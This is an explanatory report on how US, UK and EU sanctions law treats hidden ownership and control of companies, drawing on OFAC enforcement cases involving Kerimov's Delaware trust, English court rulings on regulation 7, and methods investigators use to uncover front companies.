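According to the law firm Davis Polk, OFAC deliberately gave up some of its possible reach to have a rule that businesses could apply. Ownership percentages are easier to establish than influence, because a bank can ask for a shareholder register and add up the stakes, but it seldom sees the emails that would show whether a board takes orders.

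OFAC can still reach a controlled company by sanctioning it by name. The usual ground covers anyone who is "owned or controlled by" a sanctioned person, or who has acted for one, directly or indirectly. *Treasury Sanctions Global Russian Military Supply Chain* (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2022) shows how far this can extend. In November 2022 OFAC sanctioned Gulnara Kerimova, a daughter of the Russian billionaire and senator Suleiman Kerimov. It also sanctioned Laurin Katz, a Swiss man who was president of her four French property companies, for acting on her behalf. It then sanctioned a Swiss investment firm for its links to Katz. OFAC did not have to establish 50% ownership for any of these decisions.

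The ground covers ownership, control and agency together, so the announcement does not show which of them OFAC had found in the case of the Swiss firm. OFAC must also investigate a company before sanctioning it by name, and the company may go on trading until the investigation is finished. Until then, its American customers rely on the 2014 guidance, which advises caution in dealing with companies that sanctioned persons may control. If such a company is merely a go-between, an American who signs a contract with it may be dealing indirectly with the sanctioned person, which is illegal however few of the company's shares that person owns.

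### Kerimov's nephew and the trust in Delaware

The fullest public account of how OFAC uncovered a front concerns Kerimov's own money. It comes mainly from OFAC's June 2025 enforcement release fining GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm (OFAC, 2025). These are the findings of a government agency, not a court.

In 2016 GVA was looking for money to invest in an American company, which ICIJ's *Venture capital firm hit with $216 million penalty for ‘egregious’ violations* identifies as Luminar, a maker of laser sensors for self-driving cars. GVA's senior managers visited Kerimov at his estate in France in June and August. On the August visit they travelled on his private plane and spent several days showing him prototypes. He agreed to invest. They were told to speak to his nephew, Nariman Gadzhiev, from then on, and Gadzhiev passed on the wishes of someone he called "the Investor".

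The $20 million came that September from Prosperity Investments, a partnership in Guernsey, and went into GVA Auto, a Delaware company that GVA had set up to hold the Luminar stake. In July 2017 Heritage Trust, also in Delaware, became the owner on paper of Kerimov's American assets. The trust owned Definition Services, a company in the British Virgin Islands, which owned Prosperity, so anyone tracing the Luminar investment upwards would have arrived at a trust. According to Bloomberg's *Citi Oversaw $1 Billion for Trust US Tied to Sanctioned Oligarch* (2025), Citigroup had set up the trust with money that originally came from Kerimov.

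OFAC sanctioned Kerimov on 6 April 2018 as an official of the Russian government. GVA asked lawyers whether it could keep managing the investment. On 15 May they advised that Prosperity was not blocked, because no sanctioned person nominally owned 50% or more of it. OFAC later said this was incorrect because Kerimov had kept a property interest in Prosperity through the trust. But the lawyers had also warned GVA that no sale or transfer of the shares could involve Kerimov, directly or indirectly.

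GVA ignored the warning and in December 2018 signed an agreement moving Prosperity's interest, then worth $18.5 million, to Definition. Heritage Trust owned both, so the ultimate owner did not change.

In June 2019 GVA tried to sell the interest for $20 million, and its correspondence shows how the front worked. Heritage Trust had an American fiduciary, a person legally responsible for managing its property, who had to approve any sale. Before sending the fiduciary a formal proposal, GVA informally sent the terms to Gadzhiev so that he, and through him Kerimov, could comment. When the fiduciary was slow to decide, GVA asked Gadzhiev to help get an answer. The fiduciary eventually replied that Definition was "unable to proceed with this transaction at this time".

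An investigator who read only the formal letters would have seen an independent fiduciary consider an offer and turn it down. The messages to Gadzhiev connected the decision to Kerimov. The fiduciary's refusal doesn't show that Kerimov had lost his influence, because OFAC's account doesn't include the reason the sale fell through.

GVA tried again in August 2020, when it offered this investment and two others for $50 million and once more consulted Gadzhiev. By April 2021, after Luminar had gone public, the stake that Kerimov had bought for $20 million was worth about $436 million, and GVA was preparing to distribute the shares as soon as a temporary ban on selling them expired in June.

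That April, OFAC learned that someone was about to transfer the shares, allegedly for the benefit of a sanctioned person, and traced the shares to Heritage Trust. A dispute between GVA and Definition over how to divide the proceeds also delayed the distribution. On 23 June 2022 OFAC notified the trust that its property was blocked. The trust then held about $1.3 billion, and OFAC believed all of it was about to leave the country. Kerimov had been under sanctions for more than four years. In that time Citigroup had administered over $1 billion of transactions for the trust, Bloomberg reports.

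OFAC had a second ground for blocking the trust. Axios' *U.S. blocks $1B in Delaware trust tied to Russian oligarch* (2022) reports that another of Kerimov's nephews, Ruslan Gadzhiyev, had been a beneficiary, and that the United States had sanctioned him in March 2022. GVA's dealings took place before he was sanctioned, so the penalty against it had to be based on Kerimov's own interest. OFAC sanctioned Nariman Gadzhiev in November 2022 for acting on his uncle's behalf.

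Some of the evidence against GVA came from its own 2023 federal court filing about the investment, in which it said that Kerimov had "installed" Gadzhiev to manage it. In 2021, GVA had answered a subpoena with about 173 documents and certified that it had handed over everything. After OFAC notified it of a proposed penalty two years later, it found about 1,300 more.

OFAC fined GVA $215,988,868, the most the law allowed. The maximum for a sanctions violation can be twice the value of the transaction. GVA's four dealings were worth $18.5 million, $20 million, $50 million and, for the planned distribution, $18.5 million. Twice their total of $107 million is $214 million. The remaining $1,988,868 was for failing to comply with the subpoena for 28 months.

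### Knowing and having reason to know

A second firm that managed money for Kerimov, IPI Partners, paid about one-nineteenth as much as GVA. IPI, a private equity firm in Chicago, took $50 million from Definition for a fund that built data centres. A senior member of its investment committee had met Nariman Gadzhiev in San Francisco in August 2017 and spent an afternoon with Kerimov in Nice that November. For four years after the sanctions, IPI continued to call on Definition for money, distribute profits to it and collect fees. OFAC (2025) counted 51 dealings and settled with IPI in December 2025 for $11,485,352.

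Unlike GVA, IPI had taken steps that might look like ordinary diligence. It checked the names in the investment documents against OFAC's list and found no matches. It obtained a written statement that Kerimov was not affiliated with Definition or its owners, and a formal assurance that no sanctioned person would benefit. Its lawyers read the trust papers, which showed that Kerimov had supplied the money but gave him no role. They advised IPI that he did not formally own 50% of Definition, but did not warn it about indirect dealings.

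But IPI hadn't told the lawyers about the meetings with Kerimov and his nephew, or that the banker who introduced them had been described as Kerimov's "gatekeeper". OFAC concluded that IPI had reason to know the assurance was inaccurate and that it was dealing with Kerimov indirectly. OFAC treated GVA's violations as wilful and "egregious", so the fine started at the legal maximum. It classed IPI's violations as non-egregious, started from $14,356,690 and reduced that by a fifth.

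In its own papers, OFAC uses "gatekeeper" in another sense, to mean a professional whose services a hidden controller usually needs, such as a lawyer or an investment adviser. OFAC pays attention to gatekeepers because they often meet the person whose name doesn't appear in the documents. GVA's managers and IPI's committee member had been to Kerimov's house.

In a third, harder case, an American lawyer and former government official had agreed to be a fiduciary for a trust that a Russian oligarch had funded almost entirely. After OFAC sanctioned the oligarch in April 2018, the fiduciary consulted several law firms and paid one to investigate. That firm advised that the trust did not appear to be blocked. OFAC believed the firm reached this view partly because it understood that a relative of the oligarch had no real part in running the trust. The relative had no formal authority, but had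 often dealt with investors and fiduciaries on the oligarch's behalf and continued to do so.

OFAC (2025) decided that the fiduciary should have recognised from personal experience that the relative's involvement let the oligarch retain control over decisions. The fiduciary, whom OFAC did not name, paid $1,092,000 to settle 122 apparent violations. OFAC added that it can enforce sanctions without proof of fault (strict liability).

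### What OFAC means by a sham

On 31 March 2026 OFAC drew these cases together in an advisory, *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion*. It defines a sham transaction as one in which a sanctioned person gives up property on paper but conceals a continuing interest in it. OFAC takes a functional view of property interests, considering practical and economic realities and not only legal title. If an oligarch puts his jet into a trust for his wife and keeps flying in it, OFAC may decide that he still has an interest in the jet.

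This test is looser than the one English judges took from *Snook*, which requires everyone involved to share the intention to mislead. Under OFAC's approach, a sanctioned person could have an interest in a trust's property even if an honest trustee carried out every term of the trust deed.

The advisory lists seven red flags:

1. The terms are commercially unreasonable, for instance because the buyer paid far too little.
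2. The new owner is a relative or close associate.
3. The transfer has no clear purpose, or the new owner has little relevant experience.
4. The structure is needlessly complicated and involves higher-risk jurisdictions.
5. The sanctioned person is still involved in using, managing or disposing of the property.
6. The transfer took place shortly before or after the sanctions.
7. People give vague or evasive answers about the sanctioned person's involvement, or none at all.

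No flag or combination of flags is decisive. A sale to an unrelated buyer at market value in a competitive market would suggest that the buyer is not a front. OFAC expects people to use the list only when information suggests that a sanctioned person had a "prior, documented interest" in the property, so a bank need not investigate every customer who has bought shares from a relative.

The advisory does not have the force of law, according to its first footnote. OFAC could not fine a bank just for ignoring a red flag. It would have to show that the bank had dealt in blocked property or broken another binding rule. But a bank that had ignored several flags might find it hard to persuade OFAC that it had no reason to know.

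One of the advisory's examples is Vladimir Potanin, a Russian billionaire. He transferred Sentimare Enterprises, a Cypriot company he ultimately owned, to four foundations in Liechtenstein, each for the benefit of one of his young children. The United States sanctioned Potanin in December 2022. OFAC concluded that he still had an interest in the foundations and stopped their money from moving through American banks. In June 2024, the United States sanctioned Sentimare and the foundations by name, saying that he controlled them.

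Before June 2024, the banks had to examine the four foundations and conclude that the father had kept an interest in them, although his children were the only beneficiaries. After that, a clerk could find the foundations on a list.

### A clear line, or only a starting point

Lawyers disagree about whether the advisory changed anything. Davis Polk argues that it undermines the 50 Percent Rule, which businesses had relied on. Under that rule, a sanctioned person's ability to direct a company was not enough to block it. OFAC had already warned about shams in an FAQ about sanctioned persons who sell down their stakes, but Davis Polk understood that warning to cover people who secretly kept *ownership*. The advisory refers more broadly to an *interest*, which might include mere influence over how a company uses its assets. If so, the firm sees little to stop the exception for shams from displacing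 the rule.

Davis Polk also complains that OFAC gives no examples of how to clear a red flag, although most red flags can have innocent explanations. Wealthy parents put property in trust for their children whether or not they expect sanctions. An owner who honestly wants to protect a business from expected sanctions will also sell it shortly before they are imposed.

Alpert and Zhang's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* (2026), written for the law firm Jenner & Block, argues that the rule still stands but is "a floor, not a ceiling", and that the advisory only formalised what the enforcement cases had made clear. *OFAC Issues Guidance on “Sham Transactions” and Sanctions Evasion*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, agrees that the concern about shams is not new, but says the GVA and IPI cases had created uncertainty. WilmerHale's *50 Percent is Not Enough* (2026) argues that the advisory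 needs to be reconciled with the rule, which had been useful because it was effectively a bright line.

The 2014 guidance gives OFAC some support, because the page that sets out the 50 Percent Rule also says that blocked property includes "interests of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect". The rule identifies companies whose property a sanctioned person always has an interest in, but it does not exclude other ways of having an interest.

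Still, Davis Polk has a point about companies and trusts. When OFAC told GVA that Prosperity was blocked, it did not identify any share or legal entitlement that Kerimov had kept. It cited where the money had come from and who was consulted about it. A lawyer who read only the published rule in May 2018 could reasonably have reached the same conclusion as GVA's lawyers.

The complaint that OFAC punished people for following legal advice is weaker for GVA and IPI. GVA disregarded the most important part of its advice, and IPI's lawyers did not have the important facts. The fiduciary is the critics' best example, having sought advice repeatedly and cooperated with the investigation. But the lawyers' opinion in that case depended partly on a mistaken belief about the relative, which the fiduciary could have corrected. None of the three was a stranger who relied on an ownership percentage and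 knew nothing else. It is unclear how OFAC would treat such a stranger, though under strict liability ignorance would not be a complete defence.

### H sells to a nephew

Suppose H owns all of Example Trading Ltd, a company worth £2 million, through four nominees. H expects OFAC to impose sanctions and has the nominees transfer 51% of the shares to H's nephew, a physiotherapist, for £100. The nominees keep the other 49% on trust for H. Ten days later OFAC sanctions H, who goes on emailing the director.

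Judged by ownership percentages alone, the company is not blocked, because H owns 49% and the nephew's 51% does not count, as he is not under sanctions. An American broker or bank holding H's 49% would have to freeze it, because it is a sanctioned person's property. An American supplier could deal with the company but should be careful, because H has a large stake and may be in control.

If the transfer was a sham, H still owns 100%, and the company has been blocked since the day of the sanctions. Even if the nephew really owns 50% and holds only 1% for H, H's total is 50%, which is enough to block the company.

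Most of the red flags are present. The buyer is a nephew who knows nothing about the business and paid £100 for shares worth about £1 million. The timing is suspicious, and nobody has offered a commercial reason for the sale. The continuing emails are the most serious sign, because they show that the change of majority owner hasn't changed who makes the decisions. However, the structure is not especially complicated and involves only Britain. Nobody will know whether the nephew gives evasive answers until someone asks him why he chose this investment.

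The same transfer could be honest. Suppose the nephew had managed the company's warehouse for ten years, borrowed £1 million to pay for the shares and replaced the director, and H's emails had then stopped. The family connection and the timing would still be red flags, but it would be hard to call the sale a sham on those two facts alone. H could also have made a genuine sale after the sanctions if it took place entirely outside American jurisdiction and involved no Americans, a condition Paul, Weiss quotes from OFAC's published answers. OFAC does not recognise an unauthorised transfer of blocked property that is in the United States or held by Americans.

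An American bank handling one of Example Trading's dollar payments may be unaware of all this. The share register lists only the nephew and some small shareholders, and H's old interest is recorded only in the declarations of trust. Without those, the bank has no documented prior interest to prompt a search for red flags. The company could still be blocked, because the 50 Percent Rule applies even if nobody has noticed the owner. The accountant who drew up the declarations is in a worse position, since he knows whose shares they were.

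If OFAC obtained the emails, it could sanction Example Trading by name as a company that H controls, without deciding whether the sale was a sham. From that day, American businesses would have to treat the company as blocked, even if the nephew had paid full price.

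## How UK and EU sanctions law tests for hidden control

If H keeps 49% of Example Trading Ltd and goes on emailing instructions to the director, the American 50 Percent Rule does not block the company. British and EU sanctions probably would freeze its assets, because H still controls it. The freeze applies as soon as the facts meet the test, even if the company is not on a sanctions list, so banks, suppliers and shipowners have to work out for themselves whether the company is covered.

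### Regulation 7

The best-known version of the British test is regulation 7 of the Russia (Sanctions) (EU Exit) Regulations 2019. The Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), part of the Treasury, enforces it and reproduces it in its *Ownership and Control Test in UK Financial Sanctions Regulations* (2026). A sanctioned person owns or controls a company if either of two conditions holds.

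The first is that the person holds, directly or indirectly, more than 50% of the shares, more than 50% of the votes, or the right to appoint or remove a majority of the board.

The second condition covers a person who, on any reasonable view of the facts, could get the company run as they wish if they chose to. They need only be able to do this "in most cases or in significant respects". The means do not matter, so a contract would count and a relative's loyalty might too.

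Meeting either condition freezes all of the company's assets, including whatever belongs in substance to its other shareholders.

The second condition, usually called the control test, is wider than the test for a shadow director, which requires that the directors habitually obey that person. Under regulation 7, H meets the condition if H could have the company run as H wishes, even if H has never tried.

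### A power that nobody has used

OFSI uses the term "hypothetical control" for control that a person could exercise but shows no sign of exercising. Its example is Person A, who founded and owned Company X. After coming under sanctions, A transfers all the shares to three associates and resigns as director. The associates run the company without consulting A. But before the sanctions, the shareholders had signed a deed that lets A nominate and remove a majority of the directors at any time by written notice. A has not used the deed since the sanctions began, but still could.

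The deed also seems to meet the first condition, which covers the right to appoint or remove most of the board, so OFSI did not need the control test to freeze Company X. A clearer example of that test would be a case where A had no such deed, only three associates who would do as A asked.

OFSI includes unused power in the control test because sanctioned people can hide behind trusts, proxies and long chains of companies. Someone who expects an investigation can stop giving orders for a year and let the board carry on as before. If only orders counted, the company could trade freely while that person kept the power to take it back.

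### Every company in Russia

The breadth of the control test became a practical problem in 2023, in *Mints v PJSC National Bank Trust*. Two Russian banks were suing the businessman Boris Mints and his sons for $850 million. One of the banks, National Bank Trust, was not itself under British sanctions, but Russia's central bank owned about 99% of it. The defendants argued that President Putin or the central bank's governor, Elvira Nabiullina, controlled National Bank Trust. Britain had sanctioned both.

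The High Court judge held that control through political office did not count, partly because every company in Russia might otherwise be under Putin's control. The Court of Appeal disagreed because, as Watson Farley & Williams' *Sanctions Enforcement* (2026) explains, it found no limit in the regulation on how a person might achieve control. Sir Julian Flaux, who gave the judgment, said that Putin "could be deemed to control everything in Russia". He thought that if this was absurd, the government was at fault for sanctioning Putin without thinking through the consequences.

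These remarks did not bind later courts, because the Court of Appeal had already decided that the banks could obtain a judgment even if sanctions applied to them. They also rested on the banks' concession, rather than on evidence, that if political office counted, Putin or Nabiullina could influence National Bank Trust in significant respects. JD Supra's *Losing control* points out that "could be deemed" is not a finding that Putin did control everything.

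Even so, a British firm that paid a hotel bill in Kazan could now wonder whether the law treated the hotel as controlled by Putin. In November 2023 the government said in guidance that it did not presume an official controlled a private company merely because of where the company was based, and that there had to be evidence about the particular company. The guidance could not change the law, but Binns (2026), in *Sanctions 2026*, thinks it effectively prevents OFSI from punishing anyone on the wider reading. He is less sure that it would stop a company from relying on *Mints* to escape a contract.

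That same month, in *Litasco v Der Mond Oil*, a Swiss subsidiary of the Russian oil company Lukoil sued for money it was owed, and the defendants argued that sanctions prevented them from paying. Mr Justice Foxton was willing to assume that Putin could take control of the subsidiary if he decided to, but held that this was not enough, because regulation 7 concerns "an existing influence", not one a person might gain later. Otherwise, Putin would arguably control companies he had never heard of. Foxton also thought it wholly implausible that the subsidiary would spend the money as Putin wished.

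But regulation 7 includes the words "if P chose to", where P is the sanctioned person. On this reading, only existing influence counts, so those words seem to have no purpose.

### Four types of control

A deputy High Court judge, Nicholas Thompsell, tried to reconcile the two cases in a July 2024 case about Anatoly Motylev, a bankrupt Russian living in London. Four collapsed Russian banks he had once controlled accounted for just over half of the £741 million creditors were claiming from him. A Russian state agency was winding up the banks, and Nabiullina chaired its supervisory board.

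Motylev's trustees in bankruptcy did not know whether to treat the banks as controlled by Nabiullina or Putin, and OFSI would not give an opinion. The trustees risked prosecution and fines if they wrongly dealt with the banks, but the banks could sue if the trustees wrongly refused to deal with them.

The judgment, Thompsell (2024), in *Kevin Hellard & Ors v OJSC Rossiysky Kredit Bank (in liquidation)*, divides control into four types:

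1. *De jure control* is an absolute legal right to control the company, for example under its constitution.
2. *Actual present de facto control* means that someone with no legal right is manifestly "calling the shots".
3. *Potential future de jure control* means that the person has no legal right to control the company now but has the legal means to get one, such as an option to buy most of the shares.
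4. *Potential future de facto control* means that there is no evidence of the person exercising control, but there is good reason to believe that they could do so in some way if they wished.

(OFSI's call for evidence swaps the names of the last two, so a reader who compares the documents should follow the judgment.)

Documents can prove legal rights and options, and past events can prove present control. Potential future de facto control is much harder to prove, because there is no legal power to point to and no history of its use. Thompsell thought it would be very rare. He gave the example of a billionaire who could afford to buy a listed company but doesn't control it, because the shareholders would still have to accept his offer. Likewise, not everyone who could get a gun controls the local convenience store, because the prospect of prison would deter most people from robbing it.

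Thompsell drew two limits from these examples. A person does not have control if getting control would depend on other people's cooperation, or if the likely penalties or other disadvantages would put the person off. He admitted that he was adding to the words of the regulation, but thought this necessary to avoid absurd results.

Thompsell found that, on the evidence he had, the trustees had no reasonable cause to suspect that Putin or Nabiullina controlled the four banks. Either of them could have directed the liquidators only by flouting the agency's constitution or putting their own people in charge of it, which would have required help and been politically damaging. He did not rule out control altogether, because that would have required more evidence about Russian law and how the Russian government worked in practice.

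The limit about cooperation makes sense for presidents and billionaires, but it fits nominees badly, because control through a nominee always depends on the nominee's cooperation. Suppose H had stopped emailing Example Trading's director on the day of the sanctions, and the director had then run the company alone. H could take charge again with one message, but only if the director obeyed it. Under a literal reading of *Hellard*, H might not control the company. A court would probably resist that result. It could treat the director's two years of obedience as good reason to expect more, or find that H's control had never ended.

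National Bank Trust returned to the High Court in January 2025, when trustees in two other bankruptcies wanted to pay it a dividend. The bank did not repeat its concession from *Mints*, and OFSI had told its solicitors that it did not consider the bank to be under Putin's or Nabiullina's control. The judge agreed and, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Ownership and control of Russian entities* (2025), reasoned that if it were reasonable to expect that either of them could control the bank, there would by now be some evidence that one of them had. He still told the trustees to check for changes before each payment.

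His inference is fair for a large state-owned bank that lawyers and officials had been examining for years. It would be weaker for a small company with a nominee director, where evidence may be lacking only because nobody has seen the company's emails.

The Supreme Court agreed in January 2024 to hear an appeal in *Mints*, but Simmons & Simmons noted in May 2025 that lawyers were having to work without its ruling.

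### Sales to a brother, a wife and a colleague

Other cases have concerned owners who said they had sold their companies or stepped back from them. In November 2021 the tanker *Catalan Sea* arrived at the Russian port of Primorsk to load crude oil from a company called Neftisa. The EU had sanctioned Neftisa's former majority owner, Mikhail Gutseriev, in June, and Britain had sanctioned him in August. In July a Russian newspaper had reported that he had transferred the company to his brother, keeping 7%, and that his brother had replaced him as chairman. The shipowners refused to load the oil.

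The company that had chartered the ship produced a letter from Neftisa and opinions from two international law firms to show that Gutseriev was no longer in control. In May 2026 the Court of Appeal held that the shipowners had been entitled to refuse. Their contract let them refuse orders that, in their reasonable judgment, would "expose" them to sanctions, and the court held that a real risk was enough. They did not have to show that Gutseriev probably still controlled Neftisa, and the court did not find that he did.

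Foxton, by then an appeal judge, gave the leading judgment in *Tonzip Maritime (Singapore) PTE Ltd v 2 Rivers PTE Ltd* (Foxton, 2026) and explained why the legal opinions and the letter did not help. The lawyers had been told to assume the facts in question, including, in one opinion, that the brother took no instructions from Gutseriev. Their information came from Neftisa, which would have been party to any pretence. A company would have sent the same kind of letter if the transfer had been cosmetic. A bank should give equally little weight to a similar letter from Example Trading's director.

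The case may not be over, since it is going on to the Supreme Court according to the title of Hicks (2026), in *Sanctions clause interpreted by the Court of Appeal*. The decision also depended on a sanctions clause in the contract, and a shipowner without such a clause might need to prove that sanctions prohibited the voyage.

*Vneshprombank v Bedzhamov* (2024) is closer to the wording of the regulations. Sanctioned people held 95% of A1, a company funding a lawsuit, until March 2022, when a Mr Fayn was said to have bought their stake. The price was surprisingly low, there were signs that Fayn had acted as a nominee before, and he did not explain how he would run the business. The court found reasonable cause to suspect that the old owners were still in control, but held that such suspicion does not make a deal unlawful unless there is also control in fact.

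Where a sale to a relative looks doubtful, the government can take the simpler step of sanctioning the relative. Since 2022, the Russia regulations have allowed it to sanction people for being immediate family members of someone already under sanctions, including nieces and nephews. In 2026 the High Court upheld sanctions on Sarvar Ismailov, a nephew of the billionaire Alisher Usmanov, though nobody alleged that Ismailov had done anything wrong. If H were under the Russia sanctions, ministers could do the same to H's nephew. Example Trading would then be frozen because of the nephew's own 51%, whether or not H still controlled it.

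### Asking firms to prove a possibility

The firms that have to apply the control test make the strongest complaints about it. A criminal conviction generally requires proof that the defendant knew, or had reasonable cause to suspect, what they were dealing with, but OFSI can impose a civil fine for breaches after 15 June 2022 without proving either. When Thompsell gave judgment, the maximum fine was £1 million or half the value of the funds, whichever was greater. He thought it might seem "somewhat unfair (if not Kafkaesque)" to fine people who had committed no offence.

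OFSI considers how carefully a firm investigated. It looks for research into the company's formal ownership and any informal influence over it, direct questions to the company, and regular checks afterwards. Careful research makes a fine less likely but does not rule one out.

A firm is safer refusing a payment than making it, because section 44 of the Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018 protects it from being sued if it reasonably believed that it was complying with sanctions. Steinmetz (2026), in *Applying UK Sanctions to group structures*, notes that the protection covers the debt, the interest and the associated legal costs. A bank in doubt about a customer therefore has good reason to refuse the payment, and honest companies with a Russian name or a shareholder who raises doubts may lose their bank accounts. OFSI itself suspects that strict liability has made this more common.

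In February 2026 OFSI asked firms for evidence about hypothetical control, and received 42 responses by the April deadline. According to OFSI's summary, *Ownership and control*, firms faced the problem most often under the Russia sanctions, in cases involving trusts, state-linked companies and politically connected people. Deciding on limited information raised their costs, because they paid for outside lawyers and referred decisions to senior staff. They found classifications of control helpful for understanding the idea but not always reliable for applying the test. They disagreed about what to do, and the summary gives no breakdown of their views. Answers from 42 self-selected respondents also cannot show how often sanctioned people hold power in reserve.

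One possible reform is to delete the hypothetical element. Binns explains that the test would then be whether the company was in fact run as the sanctioned person wished. Firms would no longer have to guess what might happen, but they would still have to find out who gives the orders, which is hard when the orders are private. H could also evade the test by stopping the emails until the bank had finished its checks.

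Less would be lost than OFSI's example suggests, because Person A's deed would still freeze Company X under the first condition. The companies most likely to escape would be those where the only evidence of control is loyalty. Firms find these companies the hardest to assess, and Thompsell thought the test would rarely cover them anyway.

The government has not changed the test. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) reported in August that ministers were still considering two changes to the ownership rules that would both bring them closer to EU and US rules.

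### The European test, and all three compared

The first change is to the threshold. In the EU, as in the United States, a sanctioned person owns a company at 50% *or more*, while in the UK it takes *more than* 50%. The second is to how stakes are added together. If two sanctioned people each own 30% of a company, the EU and the United States count 60%. The UK doesn't add the stakes together unless the two people hold their shares under a joint arrangement or one holds shares on the other's behalf, so otherwise neither stake is enough.

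The EU also has a control test, which its authorities apply case by case using a list of factors. These include the power to appoint or remove most of the board, control of most of the votes through an agreement with other shareholders, and dominant influence over the company, with or without a formal right to it. The dominant influence factor could cover H's emails. One of the law firms in the *Catalan Sea* case advised that EU authorities might find that Gutseriev controlled Neftisa if he influenced how his brother voted.

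An English court had to apply the EU test in 2025, in *EuroChem v Société Générale*. A Russian fertiliser company demanded payment from two banks under guarantees for a building project. The founder of its parent group, Andrey Melnichenko, was under EU sanctions. On paper he had given up the business, which belonged to a trust with his wife as the supposed beneficiary. Mr Justice Bright found that she was his proxy and that he still owned and controlled the company, so the banks did not have to pay.

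Bright also found that under EU law, a sanctioned person who owns or controls a company is presumed to control all its assets. Anyone who wants to deal with the company can rebut this presumption by showing that the money will not reach or benefit the sanctioned person, for instance because effective barriers keep that person away from the company's accounts and daily business. Steinmetz thinks British courts might adopt the same presumption, but it would fit awkwardly with regulation 7, under which ownership is enough even without control.

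The table shows how the three sets of rules apply to Example Trading, assuming that H is under sanctions in all three places, that no other shareholder is, and that the nephew really owns the shares H no longer holds.

| H's position | UK | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns 49% and has no influence | Not frozen | Not frozen | Not blocked |
| Owns 49%, and the director still follows H's emails | Frozen, because H has control | Presumed frozen, because H has control | Not blocked unless OFAC sanctions the company by name |
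| Owns exactly 50% and has no influence | Probably not frozen | Presumed frozen, because of ownership | Blocked |

In every case H's own shares are frozen, even if the company is not. The British answer for a 50% stake is only "probably" because H might still meet the control test. With half the votes, H could block an ordinary resolution but not pass one, so H could stop the nephew from replacing the director but could not replace the director alone. That looks more like a veto than control, though a veto over enough important decisions might let H get their way "in significant respects".

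If the nephew is really holding his shares for H, H owns the whole company under all three sets of rules.

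## How hidden controllers are found, and how often they are missed

Banks, registrars and judges can apply their tests for hidden control only to facts that someone has found. At Example Trading Ltd, those facts are in H's emails, the nominees' declarations of trust and the bank statements, none of which is public.

### Where the proof comes from

An investigator may need to prove that a suspected controller owns the company, instructs its director, or benefits from its money. Evidence that strongly supports one of these claims often does little to support another.

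| Source | What it can prove | Who can obtain it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank mandates and payments | Who could operate the account, and who benefited | The bank, police and sanctions authorities using their legal powers, and a liquidator for the company's own accounts | The nominee signs and lends H the password, or the money passes through countries that are slow to help |
| Emails and letters | Instruction | A liquidator, an authority with a subpoena, or an opponent in a lawsuit | People delete them, withhold them or give orders by telephone |
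| Shared addresses and directors | A connection between companies, but not who controls them | Anyone, if the register is public | Many honest companies share them too |
| Gatekeepers' files | Ownership, and often instruction | Supervisors, police and courts | Legal privilege protects some of a lawyer's files, and the client may have lied |
| Leaks | Ownership, and sometimes instruction or benefit | Whoever receives them | They cover one firm's clients up to one date |
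| Nominees who talk | Ownership, instruction or benefit | Anyone can ask, and some authorities can compel an answer | The nominee may lie, or may know only a go-between |

A company uses a bank mandate to tell its bank who may operate its account. Example Trading's mandate would name the director, even if H had the password and made every payment. The payments are harder to disguise, because H presumably wants the profits. If all four shareholders forward each dividend to the same account within a day, their bank statements show a link between them that the share register does not.

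A liquidator takes over the company's records and can read the director's work emails without asking H. Under section 236 of the Insolvency Act 1986, a court can also order anyone likely to have information about the company to produce documents or answer questions, though English judges have disagreed about whether they can use this power against people abroad. OFAC can issue subpoenas, but it may not know when an answer is incomplete, as GVA Capital's was.

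A successful court order may also reveal only another front. ICIJ reports that a lawyer named Hupkes, who was looking for missing money, asked the crypto exchange Huobi who owned a suspicious wallet. Huobi referred Hupkes to the authorities in Seychelles. A Dutch judge then ordered Huobi to answer or face a fine of up to $2.1 million, and in November 2023 Huobi named the owner, another crypto exchange.

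Gatekeepers' files can be the best evidence of ownership, since a formation agent or accountant is supposed to ask who the client is, but the files are only as reliable as the gatekeeper. In October 2026, Law360's *Deloitte Accused Of Helping Hide Abramovich's £508M Assets* reported an allegation that Deloitte's firm in Cyprus had helped falsify documents to conceal the Russian billionaire's wealth. A false file can do more harm than a missing one, because a bank may later rely on it.

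Leaks have exposed arrangements that no authority was looking for. Open Ownership's *Leveraging information about ownership networks to improve taxation* describes one from the Paradise Papers, a leak of offshore firms' files. British actors had their earnings paid to agents, who sent the money to trusts and companies in Mauritius. The actors then borrowed it back and never repaid the loans. A share register would not have revealed this, because the evidence that the actors benefited was in the loans.

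### Searching the registers in bulk

Tax investigators in Britain have found fronts by looking for patterns across thousands of companies. Open Ownership describes a fraud that used "mini umbrella companies", each of which employed a few temporary workers so it could claim tax reliefs meant for small businesses. While studying directors who lived abroad, the investigators noticed that many Filipino directors had companies at the same British addresses. They began using ownership data from the Companies House website to produce a monthly list of suspected companies and the links between them.

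The pattern identified the companies but not the organisers. Investigators interviewed a British man who had signed incorporation documents for money, and his account became part of the evidence. He had appeared as the beneficial owner of nine companies until someone replaced him without his knowledge. A nominee who doesn't know he has been replaced probably knows little about who is in charge.

Denmark's company registrar has gone further and worked with the tax agency to build a risk model that uses ownership data to flag companies that may commit VAT fraud. Open Ownership gives no error rates for the Danish model or the British lists, so both are hard to judge.

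Error rates matter because most companies are honest. Suppose that 10,000 out of a million companies have hidden controllers, and a program flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It will flag 9,000 companies correctly and 49,500 wrongly, so about 85% of the companies on its list will be honest. That may be acceptable if the next step is a letter asking for documents, but it would be a serious injustice for banks to close the accounts of every company on the list.

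### Thousands of requests for an anonymous company

Nobody knows how many hidden controllers exist, so nobody can calculate what proportion escapes detection. Researchers can avoid this problem in an experiment by inventing the customers, so that they know every one is false.

In 2010 and 2011, three political scientists, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, posed as 21 invented consultants and emailed almost 3,800 firms that form companies, in more than 170 countries and territories. Each consultant wanted to limit his liability, pay less tax and keep his affairs confidential. He asked what a company would cost and what identity documents the firm needed. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) count 7,146 approaches in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*. The two approaches to each firm were at least three months apart.

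The FATF's rules require such firms to establish who their customers are. The researchers counted a firm as compliant if it required an authenticated copy of a government photo ID, partly compliant if it accepted an ordinary copy, and non-compliant if it required no identification.

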